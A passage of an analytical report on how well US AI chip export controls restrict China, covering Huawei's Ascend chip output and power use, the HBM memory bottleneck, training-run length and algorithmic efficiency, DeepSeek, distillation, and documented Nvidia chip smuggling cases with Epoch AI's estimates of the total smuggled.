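Huawei does not have to meet BIS's limits when it sells its own chips in China, but the controls restrict its access to the machines, memory and foreign factories it needs to make them. Its best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, is about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell. Huawei therefore puts 384 of these chips into one system, the CloudMatrix 384, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 chips.

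Patel and colleagues write that having five times as many chips more than makes up for each being a third as fast. The Huawei system reaches 300 petaflops (300 × 10^15 operations a second) to Nvidia's 180, but draws 559 kilowatts to Nvidia's 145. It also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory speed. To connect so many chips at full speed, Huawei spreads them over 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, and links them with 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia fits its system into one rack and uses copper cable.

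Suppose a developer wants a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, as in the first worked example. Dividing that speed by the speed of each system gives the following numbers of systems.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 333 | 556 |
| Chips | 128,000 | 40,000 |
| Power | 186 MW | 81 MW |

The Huawei cluster needs about 106 megawatts more. Over a 100-day run, that comes to 254 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $15 million at $60 per megawatt-hour.

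The chips cost far more than that. IFP's comparison of the 910C with the B30A implies a price of about $30,000 for the Huawei chip, so 128,000 of them would cost $3.8 billion. IFP estimates that an average Blackwell costs $46,000, so the 40,000 Nvidia chips would cost $1.8 billion. Running both clusters continuously for four years would widen the electricity gap to about $220 million, but that is only 6% of the price of the Huawei chips.

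The extra power also requires more buildings, transformers and cooling, which cost more than the electricity. Epoch AI's US cost model puts land, buildings and utility works at $12 billion per gigawatt, so another 106 MW would add about $1.3 billion, though construction is probably cheaper in China. Chips, buildings and electricity each cost a little over twice as much for the Huawei cluster as for the Nvidia one, which suggests that the Huawei cluster costs about 2.2 times as much overall. This estimate relies on reported chip prices and assumes that both clusters use the same share of their peak speed. It leaves out networking, where Huawei's optical links are likely to be expensive.

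Huawei's newer chips may narrow the price gap, at least for some work. The Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, has no published price, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000. At that price, Nvidia's B300 would deliver about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar at 4-bit precision, which is very low and used mainly for serving models. The two chips would offer equal memory speed per dollar. As with the H20, a Chinese company that mostly serves models is at a much smaller disadvantage than one that trains them.

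### Power at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the trade-off on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site had 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power in November 2026, in buildings filled with Ascend 910B and 910C chips. That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2, the Nvidia-based site in Memphis. Colossus 2 therefore has about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt, which is close to the ratio between Nvidia's rack and CloudMatrix. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI uses the chips' known efficiency to estimate how many the site holds. Epoch AI again derives the listed capital cost, $6.4 billion, from its estimate of IT power.

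Huawei started clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, with 19,000 H100e on 42 MW. Capacity had doubled by May 2026 and doubled again by August. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028. Electricity does not appear to have held the site back. Epoch AI estimates the site's computing power using a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding data-centre zone. Empty racks would be expected if chips were scarcer than space, although data centres seldom fill every rack.

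A building due to open in early 2028 will apparently be less efficient by this measure. It accounts for all the projected growth after 2026 and adds about 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or about 270 per megawatt. Epoch AI expects it to contain Ascend 950s, which each count as about half an H100, compared with about three-quarters for the older 910C. Huawei made the 950's processor silicon smaller, probably because a Chinese factory makes it and smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. The 950 can do low-precision arithmetic that the 910C cannot, so H100e understates its value for some tasks.

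China as a whole has plenty of power for this. At Horinger's ratio, all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026 would draw roughly 1.9 gigawatts. Patel and colleagues conclude that China is short of chips, not power. They note that since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid, which works out at about 100 gigawatts a year.

### Chip output and the memory bottleneck

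Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit. Manufacturers stack layers of ordinary memory, connect them vertically and place the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of fine wires carrying data between the two. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the world's supply. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. In the months before, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks, most of them probably for Huawei. BIS already knew of this risk. When businesses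 asked for longer notice of its 2022 controls, it replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on chipmaking equipment and components.

Epoch AI traces Huawei's 2026 production to the following sources of memory.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
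| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei also substitutes slower memory for faster memory in some chips. The 950PR has memory with less than half the speed of the 950DT's and is meant for the first stage of serving a model, when the chip processes the user's whole question at once. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data read from memory, whereas writing the answer needs little, so Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the chips that write answers.

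Measured in H100e, roughly two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese-made and smuggled HBM. The leading Chinese producer, CXMT, was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 a month by 2028. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about a million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China could supply, for over $40 billion, would raise that to 11 million H100e, or 11%.

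Even with a better memory supply, Huawei would still have weaker processors than Nvidia. Epoch AI splits the computing gap between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 it has 11 times as much usable HBM and gets 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 100 times. Export controls on advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, keep the Chinese manufacturer SMIC at about half the transistor density of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of processor circuits, but the first Ascend chip built that way isn't due until 2030. Nvidia expects to use a similar technique in 2028.

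Earlier forecasts of Huawei's production were too low. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported a target of 400,000 chips for that year, half of what Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made. IFP's range for 2026, compiled in October 2025, had an upper end of roughly 600,000 H100e. However, much of the unexpected output depended on foreign parts. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC through another company, according to Patel and colleagues, and it had the Korean memory to go with them. Output that relied on these parts is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can sustain. Even if Epoch AI's figure for 2026 were too low by half, Huawei would still make less than a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia.

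These figures give a rough leakage rate, meaning the share of lost computing power that China can replace. China accounted for about 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. If it had kept that share, it would buy about 6 million of the 23 million H100e that Nvidia will make in 2026. Huawei's 880,000 would replace about 15% of that loss, and other Chinese chip designers perhaps a few percentage points more. The licensed H200s add 1 or 2 points. The rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because nobody knows what share China would have taken during an AI boom. It also attributes all of Huawei's production to the rules, although the company was making AI chips before 2022 and would have sold some anyway.

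### Software, and the case for very large systems

Chips with the same rated speed can perform very differently, depending on the software that divides the work between them. Developers have spent more than fifteen years improving and documenting CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is over a decade younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

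The problem seems to lie more in large clusters than in single chips. Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. Its rated speed is about 76% of an H100's. A developer could tolerate that difference, but a long run on thousands of chips is more demanding because one failure can interrupt all of them. If a Huawei cluster ran at 25% of its peak speed and an Nvidia cluster at 40%, the developer in the worked example would need about 205,000 Huawei chips and 298 MW to finish in the same time, and the cost premium would rise from 2.2 to about 3.5.

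ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's Ascend chips for serving models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Weaker chips therefore also help with training indirectly, because using them to run chatbots frees Nvidia chips to train new models.

Some observers think Huawei can overcome the remaining handicaps by designing whole systems. Patel and colleagues consider CloudMatrix a generation ahead of Nvidia's systems in how it connects chips, even though its chips are a generation behind. Huawei plans to link far more chips, 8,192 in all, in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which is due at the end of 2026. Because power is cheap and available, these observers think the inefficiency hardly matters. The software could improve quickly too. American engineers refined CUDA by working with demanding customers, and Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips now have a strong incentive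 to do the same for CANN.

Two Chinese models provide some evidence that Huawei's CANN software can support a complete training run. In January 2024, iFlytek released what was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. In January 2026, Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained from start to finish on Huawei chips.

They don't prove that it can do so at the largest scale. GLM-Image is far smaller than a leading language model, and Blablová and Rahman found that the training runs Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips. A run on 8,000 Ascend 910Bs at 40% of peak speed for 100 days would reach about 10^25 operations, around a thirtieth of the total in the first worked example. Blablová and Rahman also examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than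 90% of them on Western hardware. That count ends before the shortage became severe, so the share has probably fallen.

The SuperPoD's performance is also hard to judge from its size. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips, so data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Epoch AI thinks this design could work well for models that split into many small parts, each on its own chip, but notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge. Comparing one Huawei system with one Nvidia rack is also misleading, because Nvidia's customers connect hundreds of racks into a single cluster. IFP argues that price for a given performance and the number of chips a company can make matter more than the size of one system.

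How much the argument for large systems matters depends on what the controls are for. If they are meant to prevent any Chinese developer from training a model above a certain size, weaker chips are a serious problem. The 128,000 chips in the worked example are about 30% of the 910Cs that Huawei will make in 2026, so a government-backed company could plausibly assemble such a cluster. If the controls are meant to limit China's total AI computing, clever networking does little to weaken them, because it adds no chips or memory. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would fill fewer than nine clusters of that size, with nothing left over for serving models. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.7 times as much computing power as that whole output.

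## Training for longer and with more efficient methods

A developer can ease a limit on chips, power or capital by training on fewer chips for longer. In the worked example, 100,000 chips training for 100 days performed 3.5 × 10^26 operations, and 50,000 chips would reach the same total in 200 days. The smaller cluster would draw about 69 MW instead of 138 MW and cost about $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion, including its data centre. Both runs would use the same amount of electricity.

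Training for longer adds no computing, however. The 50,000 chips are in use for the whole 200 days, so the developer can train only half as many models of that size in a year. Measured by total computing, the leakage rate of this path is zero. The path matters mainly if the rule is meant to keep individual models below a certain size.

### The longest useful run

Methods keep improving, but a developer normally settles on its methods when a run starts, so starting earlier to train for longer means using older methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out the best balance between training longer and starting later for a developer that wants the strongest model by a set date. The paper begins with the case where chips improve over time, but the algebra is the same for methods.

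Suppose methods improve at a continuous rate of g a year, so each operation achieves e^(gS) times as much in a run that starts at time S as in one that starts at time 0. With a fixed stock of chips, a run of length L that ends at the deadline T starts at T − L. Its effective compute, meaning operations adjusted for the quality of the methods, is proportional to

**L × e^(g(T − L))**

The derivative with respect to L is e^(g(T − L)) × (1 − gL), which is positive when L is below 1/g and negative when L is above it. Training for longer therefore helps up to 1/g years. Beyond that, the developer loses more from using older methods than it gains from the extra time.

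*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. That is a continuous rate of ln 6, or 1.79, per year, so the limit is 1/1.79, or 0.56 years (6.7 months).

The gains from training longer shrink well before the limit. At this rate, methods from 100 days ago are only 61% as efficient as today's. A developer that starts 100 days earlier and trains for 200 days instead of 100 gets 2 × 0.61 = 1.22 times the effective compute. If a rule has halved its chips, the extra time raises its effective compute from 50% to 61% of the original. The developer could instead start on schedule and finish the same model 100 days late. By then its methods would be 200 days old, and a rival starting a new run would need about 63% less compute to match the model.

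Other estimates of the limit differ mainly in what they assume the developer gains by waiting. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years if only chips improve, 1.2 years if methods improve too, and 6.5 months if budgets also grow. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer installs new chips during the run, which raised the 6.5-month figure to 10.2 months. Epoch AI has since updated the estimate for the case in which only chips and methods improve. It gets 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2, assuming a threefold yearly gain from methods and a 1.35-fold gain in computing per dollar. A sixfold gain from methods would shorten that to 5.7 months.

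Chip controls may lengthen the limit on training time slightly. A developer that can't buy the next generation of chips has less reason to wait for it, so only the improvement in methods counts. The limit then rises from 5.7 months to 6.7, or from 8.6 to 10.9 if methods improve only threefold a year.

The assumption that methods are fixed at the start is also too strict. In a reply on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN 2026), Vladimir Nesov infers from published data that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep training older base models. A developer that does this can adopt better data and methods partway through, so it loses less by starting early.

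### Actual runs, failures and delay

Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 leading language models released since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the 90% range is August 2025 to September 2029. Working back from May 2027 at the same rate gives runs of about 4.4 months in May 2025 and 6.1 months in May 2026. Individual runs could be much shorter or longer.

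If the trend is roughly right, developers can gain little more by training for longer. With methods improving sixfold a year, extending a run from 4.4 months to the 6.7-month limit adds about 8% to effective compute, and extending one from 6.1 months adds less than 1%.

Long runs also give more time for things to go wrong. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for OPT, an early large language model. According to the logbook, hardware failed so often that engineers could not train on 128 servers for more than a day or two at a time. But a longer run on fewer chips need not have more failures. If each chip fails at a constant rate, 50,000 chips over 200 days will fail about as often in total as 100,000 chips over 100 days, and each stoppage will idle half as many chips. Mistakes that only show up late are a more serious problem, because starting again takes twice as many days.

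Developers also dislike waiting for long training runs to finish. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 partly because more training would have taken longer, when market pressure was strong. Large runs also occupy chips that developers could use for experiments or for serving customers. Transformer quotes an estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. Such a run would occupy at least two-fifths of OpenAI's chips for months.

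### How quickly methods improve

Better methods reduce the number of operations a model needs, so they can do much more than extra time to replace chips. They are also hard to measure, because developers usually add compute and improve their methods together. Ho and colleagues first combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had used the same methods at different sizes, so differences in capability should reflect compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, capability also rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what compute could explain, so methods saved a factor of

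e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The central estimate is uncertain because the three families gave quite different results, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also calculated the rate for models with the most efficient methods, whether or not they were the most capable, and got ninefold a year.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation, uses a slower rate, with the compute required halving about every eight months over 12 years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, gives a much faster rate, with the compute required falling 16-fold to 60-fold each year. It looks at how little compute later developers needed to match an existing capability. The result depends heavily on models such as Grok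 3, whose developers seem to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Even so, the estimate is relevant to restricted developers because they mostly have to catch up.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Longest useful run, counting methods only | Delay for a developer with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2.8-fold | 11.5 months | 27 months |
| Epoch AI | 3-fold | 10.9 months | 25 months |
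| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 6.7 months | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 5.5 months | 13 months |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 4.3 to 2.9 months | 10 to 7 months |

The last column is ln 10 divided by g. It assumes that the restricted developer gets the same methods as everyone else. On the sixfold estimate, a rule that removes 90% of a developer's compute delays any given capability by about 15 months. The developer still trails its rivals, because they are improving too.

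Some of the gains may also be out of reach for a developer with little compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data had cut the compute required by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

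The small scale of their test may explain the low figure. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In a hypothetical example, one design is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard one at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. When methods work like this, the developer with the most chips gains the most from each discovery.

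### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Epoch AI reports that V3's final training run used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many.

Epoch AI credits three techniques:

- **Mixture of experts:** DeepSeek divided much of the model into specialised parts and used only a few of them for each piece of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but training compute depends on the much smaller number in use at any moment.
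- **Mixed-precision training:** The chips did some of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, which raises the peak-speed term in the training identity.
- **Multi-head latent attention:** The model stores a compressed record of the text it has already processed, which reduces the load on memory.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, so V3 is a poor example of efficient methods making chips unnecessary.

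DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, or about $2 per chip-hour, is roughly what it would cost to rent the chips for the final run. It excludes the cost of owning the chips, salaries, earlier experiments and failed runs. The run would have taken about 58 days on 2,000 chips. Those chips and their data centre would have cost around $100 million at $50,000 per H100e. DeepSeek also had a cluster of 10,000 A100s, which RAND notes it bought before the export controls.

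Developers can easily use more computing for research than for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although the final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which covers only a final run, therefore can't be meaningfully compared with an American company's whole computing budget.

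DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 set off an argument about whether the export controls had backfired. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that they had accelerated Chinese progress. It reasoned that Chinese engineers had to find efficient methods because they couldn't add more computing, while American companies with plenty of chips have little reason to economise. It also argued that China will benefit again if it later makes advanced chips of its own.

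RAND replied that better methods also help developers that have more chips. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can apply the same discoveries to larger runs, and they can test more ideas. If a shortage of computing led to better research, small start-ups would be ahead of companies that had spent more than $500 million on chips. RAND also pointed out that American developers were already making smaller, cheaper models even though export controls didn't force them to.

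RAND's argument about relative position is stronger. DeepSeek published its methods, so its rivals could use them, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the chip embargo the company's main constraint. V3 is also weak evidence for the effects of scarcity, because the H800s it was trained on have the same peak speed as H100s. But Brookings may still be right that the shortage changed what Chinese engineers worked on. RAND's argument is also little help to a government that wants to keep a particular capability out of China altogether, because efficient methods make the rule less effective for that purpose every year, whoever discovers them.

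### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that many used far fewer. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Nesov points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

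A run of 10^26 operations is less than a third the size of the worked example. At 40% of peak speed, about 14,500 H100e could finish it in 200 days. That is under 2% of the computing power in the chips Huawei will make in 2026, so a Chinese developer could probably assemble enough hardware for such a run, if the software worked reliably. Finding the methods that make 10^26 operations sufficient would be harder.

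Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit its own pace of research. That would be a problem for laws that regulate models based on the size of a training run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26, and Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 since June.

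Methods may now be improving faster than the estimates from 2025 imply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code after the first stage of training. Since early 2026 the error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute could account for part of this. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 cites an analysis by METR, the evaluation group that published the paper, which found no comparable acceleration in a broad index of capabilities. If methods really are improving faster, the longest useful training run has become shorter.

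### Whether researchers can replace chips

Good methods come from research, which needs computing. If a developer can make up for lost computing by hiring more researchers, a chip rule will do little to slow its work on better methods. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research computing per employee with the price of computing relative to wages.

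Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per person. If research depends on the raw number of operations, this suggests that computing and staff substitute easily for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Researchers could then make up for lost computing by designing better experiments and running them at a small scale.

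The other specification counts experiments close to the size of the company's leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't replace large experiments with people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This difference determines whether a chip rule slows research. Suppose a rule halves a developer's research computing and the developer responds by doubling its number of researchers. Under the equal-weight formula from earlier, research output rises 15% above its original level if the elasticity is 2.58. If the elasticity is zero, output falls to half its original level, and hiring more people doesn't raise it.

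The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they assumed that research computing was always one-third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They think the data for the first version are better. But if that version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and it does. The estimate of 2.58 also drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating computing prices.

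Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumes something in between. Progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 1. A developer that lost half its research compute would need about 1.8 times as much labour to progress at the same rate. Labour includes AI systems doing research, which also need chips, so a chip limit will increasingly restrict both inputs as AI takes over more of the work.

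*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) likewise treats better methods as partly a product of investment in computing. If this is right, a restricted developer can count on the rates in the table above only where it can copy other people's discoveries.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer can also copy a stronger model's results without knowing the methods behind them. In distillation, it collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The compute that went into the stronger model doesn't appear in the new model's total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates for this reason.

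Distillation resembles leakage more than better engineering, since the restricted developer benefits from chips that it neither owns nor rents. Limits on chips, power or capital don't prevent it, because the developer needs only access to the stronger model's answers. But someone else must train that model first, so distillation is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead.

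## Smuggling restricted chips

A developer that buys smuggled chips gets the same hardware as its American rivals and needs no extra electricity or unfamiliar software. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a sense of the demand by noting that only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

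### The route from sale to resale

Nvidia lawfully sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies. An intermediary, based in a country where buyers are allowed to have the chips, orders servers as if for its own use, then sends them to China, sometimes through another country. Brokers in China sell them to the companies that will run them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so most of the legal risk falls on people outside the country.

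CNAS describes two kinds of intermediary. Some are shell companies that buy fairly small lots from resellers in various countries. Others are working cloud companies that buy large volumes directly from server or chip makers and re-export part of what they buy. The cloud companies are probably harder to catch, because they have real data centres to show inspectors.

Public records contain traces of the smaller trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in all. The report also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most went to institutions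 with ties to the government and the defence industry. These counts include only chips that the records mention explicitly, so they are little help in estimating the total.

Criminal cases involve much larger sums. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes arrests in March 2026 over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in October, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. Singapore has charged three men in a fraud case involving $390 million of server transactions.

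### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology. The indictment alleges that they sent servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed them on to customers in China, and that they deceived auditors about it.

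One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the third man has not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial will now start in March 2027. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

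Sun's plea leaves little doubt that the scheme existed, but the volume smuggled is less certain. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. According to other passages, most of the servers the Southeast Asian company ordered went there.

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore and, according to press reports that Kondi cites, the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff had catalogued servers containing the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the other 50,000 allegedly went to China, although chips can be missing from an inventory for other reasons, such as being stored elsewhere.

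A larger allegation followed in November 2026. US officials allege that a network around Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, diverted about 240,000 restricted chips worth roughly $7.5 billion into China. The allegation comes from a Financial Times investigation. *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the investigation and adds that no charges against Huang had been reported. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* attributes the 240,000 figure to an investigation by The Information and describes most of the chips as H100s and H200s.

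Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, and he blamed a complicated supply chain. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them.

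Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the company refused to let Nvidia staff look inside some boxed servers. Huang defended an earlier statement that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, saying he had believed that Megaspeed had not sent chips to China. Congress is still investigating. According to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), a Republican senator has asked for letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials told Nvidia.

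### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, so a count at either end should give the same total. Epoch AI built one model for each end. Both models repeatedly draw random values for every uncertain quantity to produce a range of possible totals.

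The diversion model starts from a list of alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nearly nine-tenths of the evidence comes from two disputed cases. Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

- **How much reached China:** It counts between half and all of the alleged Supermicro diversion, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.
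- **Accuracy:** It assumes that about 80% of what indictments and journalists report is correct.
- **Detection:** It divides the result by the share of diversion that has come to light.

In a simplified calculation with single values, three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases add up to about 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 0.8 leaves about 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate.

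| Share of diversion detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's diversion model has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone reproduces nearly all of that range. Epoch AI gives the rate as 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, though a footnote in the same report puts the upper end at 60%.

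There is no direct evidence for any of these detection rates. Epoch AI bases its median estimate partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but investigations take time. In the Supermicro case, a long time passed between the US government's hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company and the public indictment. Some diversion from 2025 has probably not come to light yet.

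Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. Following CNAS, it assumes each vendor sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months of the H20 ban. The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which gives 120,000 chips for the year.

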